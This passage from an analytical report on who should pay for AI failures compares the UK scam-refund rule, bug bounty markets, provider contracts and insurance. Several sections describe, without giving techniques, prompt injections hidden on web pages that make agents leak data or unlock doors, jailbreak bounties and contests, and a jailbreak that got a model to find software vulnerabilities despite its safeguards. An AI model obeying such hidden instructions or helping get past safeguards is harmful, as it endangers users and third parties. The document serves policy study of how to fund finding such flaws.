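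The rule may have worked mainly because receiving firms had previously done so little to stop fraud. Their first efforts against mule accounts probably prevented more fraud per pound than further spending by sending firms would have. This supports charging a party that had been overlooked, but it does not show that half is the right share, because Frontier had no other split to compare it with.

### Reasons to doubt the 21%

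The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. Other measures also took effect at about the same time. More firms had to check that the name the customer entered matched the name on the account, and from 30 October 2024 all firms could hold suspicious payments for longer. Frontier therefore relies on the pattern across firms and on its interviews. It concludes that the rule was an important cause of the fall, but does not say how much of the fall the rule caused. Fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because AI tools help fraudsters. If so, the rule prevented more fraud than the figures suggest.

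UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that the value of comparable claims rose 20% in 2025. Frontier explains that UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it by payment date. This difference matters most for investment scams, which victims may take 18 months to report. But even without investment scams, UK Finance's total was 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier, so slow investment claims cannot be the whole explanation. Frontier's main estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it is little evidence about scams reported later.

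The number of scam payments is less encouraging than their value. It averaged 34,700 a month after the rule, down from 39,600, but by June 2025 it had reached 44,600, above its 2023 peak. Most of the increase was in low-value purchase scams. Some firms said fraudsters were also asking victims for several small payments to avoid detection.

Fraudsters may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of this increase, the added losses would cancel more than half of the £73 million. Frontier also calculates that the benefits would be £18 million higher if slower scams had fallen as much as the others. With both adjustments, the yearly result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also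 grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule, and Frontier's main figures already include much of it.

Card networks similarly put losses from counterfeit chip cards on whichever side of a transaction, the bank or the shop, had not adopted the chip. According to Moore and Anderson, fraud in shops fell after British banks switched from signatures to chip and PIN, but it soared at foreign cash machines, where thieves could use copied British cards, and in purchases made without the card present. These figures show the effect of the new cards and cannot isolate the effect of moving liability, but they show why a fall in one kind of fraud can overstate the benefit.

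Refunds also remain uneven. Firms refunded 65% of losses after the rule, up from 54%, but individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%. Some of this gap arises because firms record claims differently and because the share of losses outside the rule varies between them. The rest comes from their own decisions. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that exception. The Payment Systems Regulator says that firms now refund 97% of claims within the rule's scope, and it plans to consult before the end of 2026 on making refunds more consistent.

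### How an AI failure differs from a bank transfer

A bank transfer records the amount, the time and both accounts, so once a firm accepts that a payment was a scam, it knows who the other firm is. Because the split is fixed, nobody has to work out which firm was more careless. The same approach could work for the travel agency's customer who lost €900 because the chatbot misstated the refund terms. She could claim from the agency, which knows whose model it used and could collect half from the provider. Recovering losses would be much harder after a leak of passport details that nobody traced to the chatbot. Even in payments, only about half of victims try to get their money back.

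Someone would also have to decide what counts as a failure. For every £100 of confirmed scams, payment firms reject another £16 of claims as ordinary disputes with a seller. A chatbot's operator would face the same problem when a customer said she had been misled and the transcript was ambiguous. If no one had kept the transcript, there would be little evidence for deciding the claim.

The size of a payment loss is known at once, and more than 99% of eligible claims are below the £85,000 limit. The loss from a wrong refund or fare is just as easy to value, but the harm from bad medical advice, or from a leak that exposes thousands of people to identity theft, is harder to value. A cap that fully covers nearly all scam victims could leave most of the harm from a large AI failure uncompensated.

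Payment firms are also regulated, and most can afford to pay. For most of those with available figures, yearly refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, although one firm's rose by 2.6%. A small integrator may be unable to pay even half of a loss. If the agency with $1.5 million owed half of a $10 million loss, it would be $3.5 million short. The regulator could also see nearly the whole payments market by demanding data from 23 firms, but no comparable group of companies would reveal what thousands of integrators are doing.

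The firms that send and receive a scam payment may have no contract with each other, and most payment firms do both. A bank that pays half the loss when it receives a scam payment saves half when it sends one. A model provider and an integrator have fixed roles and a contract, so they could use fees or an indemnity to undo a British-style split, unless the law restricted such agreements.

When one provider improves its model's defences, someone who wants help with a crime would probably try another model, much as fraudsters can switch to foreign accounts. But no one is trying to cause ordinary errors, so a provider that stops its model from inventing refund terms does not push that error onto a competitor's product.

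Frontier found no evidence that refunds had made customers careless, although only 24% of people knew about the rule in January 2025. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter at the firms that reported them, but a few firms accounted for the whole increase. An AI refund scheme might attract more abuse, because a false scam claim usually requires a real payment to someone else, whereas a customer could provoke a chatbot into a bad answer without spending anything and then ask for compensation. The scheme would need an exception for jailbreaks that is clearer than the exception for careless bank customers, which firms say is hard to apply.

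Under the British rule, online platforms and telecoms companies also pay none of the refunds, although about 30% of scam losses begin on online platforms and another 31% with phone calls or texts. A prompt injection can likewise come from instructions hidden on a website that neither the provider nor the integrator owns. Charging those two would still encourage them to defend against it, but would give the website's owner no new reason to remove the instructions.

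Refunds cover only the financial harm. In a survey, 85% of scam victims reported lasting effects, which can include distress and a loss of trust in others. Frontier could not estimate a monetary value for these effects and left them out of its totals, which probably makes the rule look less valuable than it is. For AI products, such harms could make up most of the total, for example when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a child or to someone with a head injury. A rule that made companies pay only for lost money would give them no reason to prevent those failures.

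## What bounty markets reveal

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products. The company chooses how much to pay, whereas the British refund rule fixed by law what each payment firm loses to a scam. The amounts offered are among the few public figures for what AI companies will spend to find a particular kind of misbehaviour.

Each programme has a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that the company will pay for. Someone who finds such a flaw sends a report explaining how to reproduce it. The company's engineers check the report and judge how serious the flaw is. The company then pays according to a published table, normally only to the first person who reports the flaw. Disclosure rules set when the finder may tell anyone else. Anthropic, for example, asks finders to wait for its written confirmation before telling a third party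 or the public. Many companies run their programmes through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect them with testers.

### What a reward can measure

A company gains from a report if the reward and the repair together cost less than the losses the report prevents. A tester who works for money will look for flaws if the reward, multiplied by the chance of winning it, exceeds the value of the time spent. A payment of $20,000 therefore suggests that the report was worth at least $20,000 to the company, and that the time testers spend per flaw found is worth no more than that on average. Harm to other people affects the reward only if the company expects to pay for it or lose business over it.

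Suppose a single flaw in the travel agency's chatbot causes the 1% yearly risk of a $10 million passport leak. Searching for the flaw costs $5,000 of a tester's time and succeeds one time in four, so the reward must be at least $20,000. If the agency is liable and can pay in full, it has good reason to offer that much. If it has only $1.5 million, it expects to lose $15,000 and will offer no more than that. Testers who work for the money then won't search, even though $20,000 of searching would prevent $100,000 of expected harm.

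Real rewards follow such calculations loosely at best. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google barely changed the rewards in its main programme between 2013 and 2024. The old maximum was $31,337, because hackers write "elite" as 31337, and the new one is $101,010.

### How testers respond to money

That change, in July 2024, gave Wang and colleagues at Google Research an unusually good chance to measure the effect of higher rewards. Google roughly tripled the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems and left the lowest tier unchanged. The study covers 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, it includes 367 bugs from two Google programmes whose rewards did not change.

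Total reports rose by 37%, or about 13 bugs a month, but statistical tests could not establish that the rewards caused the increase. The evidence is stronger for valuable bugs, which the table shows in two overlapping groups: bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, and reports they marked as exceptionally good. Elasticity is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid.

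| Type of bug | Bugs per month | Average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptional report | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

The estimated elasticity was 7.24 for bugs in the most important systems, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 32. These bugs also provide the best evidence that the change caused an increase, because their number jumped at the time of the change. The comparison programmes had no significant increase in any type of bug.

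The averages in the table also give a rough price for additional safety. Google's monthly bill for exceptional reports rose from about $7,600 to $61,000, an increase of almost $17,000 for each extra report. That is more than the average reward because Google also paid the higher price for reports it would have received anyway. The same calculation for severe bugs also gives about $17,000. Both figures assume that the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports. If they caused only half of it, each extra exceptional report cost about $28,000.

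The number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed, but a few of the newcomers were very productive, and Google's existing researchers shifted towards the most valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants are either professionals, who go where the pay is better, or people who come across a bug while using a product and report it for a modest reward. Interviews in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) are consistent with this. Three hunters who specialised in serious bugs cared most about the top rewards, while three others looked at the rewards for minor bugs because they doubted they would find anything critical. Money was the most important benefit overall, though eight interviewees said something else mattered more to them.

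Some of Google's productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that each new programme reduces submissions to existing ones. If liability led every AI company to triple its rewards at once, total finds would probably rise by less than Google's did when it raised its rewards alone.

The same work found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly, and that no one person finds most of the bugs. A company therefore needs many testers with different skills, which is one advantage of a bounty over hiring a few. Earlier studies cited in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) also found that bounties often cost less than a company's own security work.

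Microsoft paid over $20 million in bounties across all its products, not only AI, for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $7,900 per report, or $36,000 for each of the 562 researchers it paid. The year before, it paid $17 million to 344 researchers, or about $49,000 each.

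Those averages leave out the cost of reading reports that earn nothing. Most reports to Google do not turn up a bug, and Wang and colleagues write that poor AI-written reports sometimes overloaded reviewers in 2025. Anthropic now requires a working demonstration of each flaw and may close theoretical reports written by AI. AI also helps people find real flaws, and eSecurity Planet says it drove a sharp rise in the number of reports Microsoft received in the first half of 2026.

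### What AI companies paid for in 2026

The largest AI companies pay well for flaws in their software and much less readily for bad answers from their models. The table summarises their main programmes.

| Programme | Pays for | Does not normally pay for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Safety problems that are not security flaws |
| OpenAI, safety | Attacks that hijack a user's AI agent; harmful actions by agents | Jailbreaks |
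| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety test | Narrower jailbreaks, except at its discretion |
| Anthropic, public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| Google, AI | Hidden instructions that make a product act or leak data | Jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws that affect customers | Harmful content; flaws in OpenAI's model |

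OpenAI raised its security rewards in the autumn of 2026. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. Actual payments had been far smaller, averaging $590.95 over the three months before a count in the spring, when the programme had rewarded 417 flaws since 2023, according to DIGIT.

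OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty programme to the public in March. It covers prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's data or take a harmful action, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Within a few days it had paid two people an average of $500. The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six rewards in total and a recent average of $250, the minimum reward. The essay argues that the 50% threshold is far too high, since a rare failure can still do great damage. If 10,000 people encountered an attack that works 5% of the time, it would succeed against about 500 of them. The essay acknowledges that the low number of rewards may mean that OpenAI's systems are robust.

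Jailbreaks for biological weapons are an exception to the general pattern. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its whole biosafety test, from $25,000 to $50,000. In an earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get the model to answer five questions. Only approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement can take part.

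Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in an invitation-only programme, and later up to $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In one early trial, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking its filters, according to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*. At $50 an hour, their time would have been worth more than $150,000, ten times the maximum reward. A week-long public challenge drew 339 people and over 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, or about $162 per participant. A company running such a contest can get far more work than it pays for, so the prizes are a poor measure of what the search cost.

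Independent platforms also run contests. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

Google and Microsoft both pay up to $30,000 for AI flaws under their standard terms. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of flaws Google wants reported: a hidden instruction that makes its home assistant unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's e-mail to an attacker. Awards in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* start at $250. The program excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content but normally doesn't pay for them.

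Piao and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. About 40% ran a bounty, but 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 vendors had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7.

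Providers were more open to reports than other vendors. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws, while companies that sell generative AI applications typically did not. The sample leaves out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the travel agency, and these are probably even less prepared to receive a report.

The exclusions have some practical justification. Google told testers that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI told its testers that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". If a company can't repair a flaw, or if thousands of similar ones remain, buying one report does little to reduce harm. Google's other reason, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, is weaker. That may be true of a rude answer, but a jailbreak can also produce instructions that help the user poison someone else. Most of the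 320 incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to AI vendors concerned harmful content, while the vendors' policies mostly address technical flaws. We can therefore learn least from bounty prices about the kind of harm that the public reports most often.

### When one flaw affects many products

A flaw in a provider's model can appear in every product built on it. Suppose ten travel agencies, each with $1.5 million, use the same model and face the passport leak described above. No single agency will offer the $20,000 needed to attract a tester, but together they would save up to $150,000 by finding the flaw. Each also has a reason to wait for another to pay. Even if one agency buys the tester's report, it may fix only its own chatbot and leave the other nine exposed.

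A provider that hosts the model could buy one report and fix the flaw for all ten agencies. But it has enough reason to pay only if it would bear some of their losses or if they would switch to a competitor.

A very large integrator may find it worthwhile to pay on its own. Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) promises rewards for finding critical flaws in other companies' code or in open-source code, if the flaws directly affect Microsoft's online services and no other bounty covers them. Microsoft also promises to do whatever it takes to get these flaws fixed. Everyone else who uses the code benefits without paying. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* partly attributes the company's record payments to this policy. Anthropic is less generous and may, at its discretion, pay the finder $100 when a third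 party makes the repair and Anthropic coordinates it.

Unlike with its other suppliers, Microsoft tells testers to report flaws in the OpenAI model directly to OpenAI. A tester who jailbreaks Copilot into giving dangerous medical advice could report it to both companies and be paid by neither. Microsoft normally pays nothing for reports of harmful content, and OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, although it will consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. Both companies could still fix the problem, and these policies do not show how often reports get lost between a provider and an integrator.

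There is some evidence that companies respond poorly to reports of flaws that many of them share. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues reported an attack that used invisible changes to text and worked on several commercial language systems. They received little response, and most providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

Confidentiality can also slow warnings to other AI providers. Anthropic lets people who find a flaw report similar ones in other organisations' services. But the non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's biology programme may make it harder for a participant to warn another provider whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is sensible, because criminals can use a published jailbreak until someone blocks it.

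Several proposals would make reporting less dependent on one company's rules. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues for standard disclosure procedures that all AI providers could adopt. Piao and colleagues cite a call for "supply-chain relays", which would pass a report on to the other companies it affects. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This would help companies agree on which reports are urgent. But the scale does not measure how many products or models share the weakness, which matters most for deciding who should pay for the report.

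### Legal protection for testers

Testers also take a legal risk, because looking for a flaw can involve breaking a company's terms or entering its systems without permission. Many programmes therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. This differs from the safe harbour from liability that some have proposed for AI companies. Piao and colleagues found promises to testers in 67% of policies that mention AI flaws but in only 18% of the others. Such a promise reduces testers' legal risk, so a company that makes one should get more reports for the same reward.

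Anthropic promises not to pursue people who report in good faith, but it alone judges whether they did. They must not open other people's accounts, keep any data they download or demand payment as a condition of disclosure. The promise is clearer for people who test Anthropic's software than for those who jailbreak a model, because the policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to e-mail the company about them.

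One company's promise also cannot bind another. A tester who attacks the travel agency's chatbot uses the agency's software, the provider's model and perhaps a hotel's website, and may need permission from all three. OpenAI explicitly requires tests involving connections between its agents and outside services to comply with those services' terms. A tester is therefore likely to face the most legal uncertainty with flaws that arise from combining several companies' systems.

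### Do companies offer more when they have more to lose?

If a company bases rewards on its own expected losses, making it liable for more harm should lead it to offer larger rewards. None of the studies described here tests this. Wang and colleagues measured how testers respond to rewards, not how companies set them, and Piao and colleagues compared policies without measuring each vendor's liability.

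OpenAI's bounties fit the prediction. The company can pay twice as much for an exceptional security flaw, which could expose its own systems and customers, as for a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, although the jailbreak could contribute to far more deaths. But the prices may also differ because one kind of flaw is harder to find, or because OpenAI can fix it more completely.

Two events in 2026 show companies acting after a loss or an embarrassment. In June, Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all users because it could not check their nationality. By the time the government lifted the controls after 18 days, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique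 in over 99% of cases but also caused more refusals in ordinary programming work. Anthropic also announced a new HackerOne programme for reporting similar jailbreaks and a team to watch for urgent reports around the clock.

The suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to find the next jailbreak first. But a government order caused the loss, not a duty to compensate anyone, and Anthropic was already paying for some jailbreaks before the suspension. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. The size of the loss therefore had little to do with the harm this flaw could have caused.

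OpenAI also raised its rewards after a break-in. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had got into OpenAI's systems with Claude's help. The rewards rose within weeks, but Pogorelec does not connect the two events, and OpenAI may already have been planning the increase.

A convincing test would need a change in the law that made some companies liable and not others, and data on the bounties both groups paid before and after. It would also need data on what they spend internally, since a liable company could hire more staff instead of raising its bounties. OpenAI's own engineers already use its models to find flaws and test repairs. Liability could even discourage a company from running a bounty. Under a negligence rule, a victim could cite a report the company ignored as evidence of carelessness,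 and a company that never invited reports would have fewer on file.

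## Contracts and insurance: who pays today

When an integrator opens an account with a provider, it accepts a contract that divides most losses between the two companies. A small integrator usually accepts the provider's standard terms unchanged. For the travel agency, those terms determine whether it can pass a customer's claim back to the company that trained the model.

### What the standard terms say about losses

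The table compares three companies that host their own models. Its sources are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025, and a summary of Google Cloud's terms by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | May 2025 (newer version since January 2026) | June 2025 | October 2026 |
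| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation; answers may be inaccurate | None | None |
| Limit on what the provider owes | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months | A separate clause limits the amount |
| Claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the integrator covers | Those related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those related to its inputs or to a breach of the usage rules | Those arising from its data, its applications or a breach of the usage rules |
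| Grounds for suspension | Legal duty, breach, security emergency | Legal bar, breach, risk or attack, sharply higher costs | A breach that the integrator does not fix within 24 hours |

OpenAI kept the 12-month limit and the intellectual-property indemnity in its January 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas.

The 12-month limit formally applies to both sides, but OpenAI and Anthropic exempt indemnities from it, which favours the provider. If a bad answer costs the integrator money, the limit caps what it can recover from the provider. But if someone sues the provider over the integrator's product, the integrator may owe the whole sum. The provider's own unlimited indemnity covers only intellectual property, which is rarely at issue when a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

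Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, has used a similar limit. A version of its customer agreement stored by Law Insider, a library of contract clauses, caps Microsoft's liability at what the customer paid for a subscription in the 12 months before the incident. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4, whose weights integrators can download, offers less. It gives no warranty, excludes lost profits and indirect losses, and makes the integrator cover other people's claims over its use of the model. Meta can end the licence after a breach, but it can't switch off a copy on the integrator's own machines.

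Usage rules also affect who pays, because breaking one can trigger the integrator's indemnity. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, bans, for example, content that facilitates self-harm or illegal activity. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* of May 2024 barred products that people under 18 were likely to use. An agency that sold school trips through a chatbot would have broken that rule even if the chatbot never misbehaved.

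The integrator is also responsible for what its users do. OpenAI forbids integrators to let users bypass its safety measures, and the indemnity Anthropic requires from integrators covers users' violations of its usage policy. If a customer jailbreaks the travel chatbot to get help with a weapon and a victim sues the provider, the agency may have to reimburse the provider. The contract would then put the loss on the agency, although the tests of provider filters suggest that the hosting provider can prevent this kind of jailbreak most cheaply.

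Providers have extended the same approach to agents, AI products that take actions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Google added agents to its usage restrictions and to the customer's indemnity in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

### A $2 million claim

Suppose the travel agency's chatbot tells a customer that she needs no yellow-fever vaccination. She becomes seriously ill and wins $2 million in damages. The agency has $1.5 million in assets and no insurance, and the provider billed it $60,000 for the past year. The table ignores legal costs and other creditors.

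| Outcome, in $ million | Customer receives | Agency pays | Provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agency is liable, and it recovers nothing from the provider | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Only the agency is liable, and it recovers the maximum from the provider | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| The provider is liable, and the agency owes it an indemnity | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| The provider is liable, and the agency owes it nothing | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

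The first outcome is the most likely if the customer sues only the agency. The intellectual-property indemnity does not help the agency, and OpenAI and Anthropic both make the integrator responsible for checking whether answers suit its product. To get even the $60,000, the agency would have to show that the provider broke one of its few promises. OpenAI's limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but a single wrong answer about a vaccine is unlikely to prove either.

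The customer never signed the contract between the two companies, so its liability limit does not bind her. If the law gives her a claim against the provider, she can demand the full $2 million from the provider. The provider can then seek reimbursement from the agency, because OpenAI's indemnity covers claims related to the integrator's application, which would include this one. The agency goes bankrupt after paying $1.5 million, and the provider bears the remaining $500,000. Residual liability, which Hay and Spier recommend when many users cannot pay in full, would divide the loss the same way.

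An agency with $2 million or more, by contrast, would reimburse the provider in full, so the provider would lose nothing even though a court had found it liable. A law that makes providers pay may therefore put little pressure on them unless it also restricts indemnities or many of their customers are too poor to honour them.

The last outcome could occur under Anthropic's narrower indemnity. The agency would owe Anthropic nothing if the agency had followed the rules and the claim did not relate to its inputs. But every answer responds to an input, so the two companies could argue at length about whether the claim related to the agency's inputs. They would probably do so in private, because both Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes with business customers to arbitration. Other integrators would then learn little from the result.

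A limit based on fees is also unrelated to the harm a product can do. An integrator that answers a few hundred medical questions a month might pay its provider only a few hundred dollars a year. A company that generates millions of product descriptions pays far more, so it can recover more, although its mistakes are less likely to injure anyone.

### Why copyright came first

In *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. It found that all five sold their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. They generally capped their liability at $200 or less, or at what the customer had paid. Anthropic demanded the broadest indemnity from businesses, covering essentially any claim related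 to their access to its models, even if they had followed the rules.

Anthropic has since narrowed that demand, and OpenAI's is now broader. OpenAI also promises businesses that its service will match its documentation, but that promise was already in an early version of its *Business Terms*. Some of the apparent improvement since 2023 may therefore come from comparing general terms of use with contracts written for businesses.

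The largest change concerns copyright. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any judgment or settlement. Lucariello (2023), in *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment*, attributes the promise to customers' concerns. Microsoft later extended the promise to businesses that build on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's version took effect for API customers on January 1, 2024, according to an announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. Google Cloud covers claims about both its training data and the model's output, and its customers get this protection without having to negotiate.

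No provider in the table offers a comparable indemnity for injuries, leaks or bad advice. Customer demand is one reason providers covered copyright first. The other reasons given here are inferences from how the two risks differ. The provider chose the training data, which the integrator can't inspect, so the provider is better placed to prevent and defend a claim about it. Many copyright claims also raise the same legal question, whether a company may train on protected work. A win on this question helps all of a provider's customers, and the provider has good reason to want control of the case, which the indemnity gives it. Harm from bad advice depends much more on the integrator's product and on how the person acted on the advice. A single injury could also cost far more than the integrator has ever paid in fees.

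The copyright promises are also narrower than they sound. OpenAI excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, which is much of what an integrator does. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such changes or combinations, so a claim about the model's text alone might still be covered. Google covers only paid use of the services on its list, and Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* shows that Google also excludes output the customer keeps using after receiving notice of an infringement claim.

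A provider can also withdraw the promise. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert reports that Microsoft removed the copyright designation from Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots, without announcing the change. A large customer might guard against this in its contract. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised not to materially reduce its output indemnity without the customer's written consent.

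### What a provider demands when it bears the loss

Microsoft's copyright promise gives a rare view of how a provider behaves once it has agreed to pay for its customers' losses. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what an integrator using OpenAI's models through Microsoft must do to keep its protection:

- Instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement.
- Test the finished product for copied material, fix significant problems and keep a report of the results.
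- For open-ended writing or code generation, switch on Microsoft's filter for jailbreaks and its detector for protected material.

Integrators normally get six months to adopt a new requirement for an existing service. If someone sues, the integrator must prove that it complied.

This resembles Shavell's contractor, who must pay for a subcontractor's accidents and therefore insists on a safety device. The jailbreak filter can also prevent harms unrelated to copyright. If Microsoft also had to pay for harm caused by dangerous advice, it could add tests for such advice to the same list, and thousands of integrators would have a reason to run them.

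The conditions can also shift risk back to the integrator. Some integrators show users answers before the filter has finished checking them, which makes the product feel faster. Microsoft does not cover text that the filter flags afterwards, so these integrators must bear the copyright risk for that text themselves.

It is harder to judge how much these rules change behaviour. Microsoft checks compliance only when a claim arrives, so an integrator that expects no lawsuit may skip the tests. An integrator that values the protection might do the minimum required for copyright and neglect failures that nobody will reimburse.

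### Do large buyers get better terms?

A bank that spends millions on a model can ask for changes that the travel agency can't, such as higher limits, a promise about accuracy or a weaker indemnity. The standard terms allow for such changes, since Anthropic accepts amendments that both sides sign and OpenAI's agreement refers to individual order forms.

Public data give little indication of how often buyers negotiate better terms. TermScout, a company that compares contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability. Only 33% offered an intellectual-property indemnity, and 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. These figures cover AI vendors in general, many of which are integrators, and do not separate negotiated contracts from standard ones. Law Insider lists Microsoft's 12-month limit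 in 64 contracts, but its samples are copies of Microsoft's own standard agreement, so they do not show what a determined buyer might negotiate.

If large buyers do get better terms, the integrators least able to absorb a loss get the weakest protection. Those integrators already have the least reason to spend on safety.

### Passing the loss to an insurer

An integrator can also try to insure itself. Its ordinary liability policy might cover a chatbot's bad advice because the policy does not mention AI, but insurers have begun to remove that cover. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

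Some companies sell insurance made for AI risks. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, checks AI agents against its own standard.

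A policy that insures against declining performance may leave much of the risk uncovered. Suppose an assessor finds that the travel chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, and it continues to do so. The wrong advice about yellow fever could be among the other 5%, and the policy might then pay nothing because the product has not become worse. The agency would need ordinary liability cover for that claim, but the new exclusions could remove that cover.

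Sellers of specialist AI policies profit when customers believe that AI is risky and that an insurer's tests make it safer, so their claims need independent evidence, such as a comparison of safety spending and product failure rates at similar companies with and without a policy. A policy encourages precautions only if they lower the premium, and a premium based only on revenue or industry would not reward testing.

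Insurance would also change who pays the $2 million. If the agency had a policy for that amount, the customer would recover everything even if she could sue only the agency. If she sued the provider instead, and the policy covered indemnities, the agency's insurer would reimburse the provider in full. The provider would no longer bear the $500,000 that the agency could not pay, so it would have one less reason to improve the model.

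The insurer could restore some of that incentive by charging integrators more when they choose a weaker model. Providers would then lose business if their models caused more claims. Suing the provider after paying a claim would achieve less, because an insurer that takes over the agency's rights is normally bound by the contractual limit too. In this example, the insurer could recover at most $60,000 of the $2 million.

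### Does demand push safety back up the chain?

During the debate over the European Union's AI Act, some people argued that the law should place duties only on the company at the end of the supply chain. They reasoned that this company would refuse to buy a model without the information and guarantees it needed to meet those duties, so model providers would have to provide both. The Future of Life Institute answered that providers were not giving legally enforceable assurances, and that small businesses lacked the bargaining power to demand them.

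Its evidence about the contracts is good, but its evidence for the prediction is weaker. The terms it covers predate the AI Act's duties, so they cannot show what integrators would demand once those duties applied. A provider can also make a model safer without promising anything in writing. An integrator with good tests can choose a safer model, and Tsoy's game shows how negotiated fees can reward a provider that leaves its customers less work.

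Providers can respond quickly to customer demand, as they did on copyright. Microsoft's customers worried about lawsuits, Microsoft promised to pay, and competitors made similar promises within months. Security may be another example. OpenAI commits to security measures and, on request, gives business customers reports by an independent auditor. But those reports cover OpenAI's own systems, and the travel agency could not learn from them whether its chatbot can resist instructions hidden on a hotel's web page.

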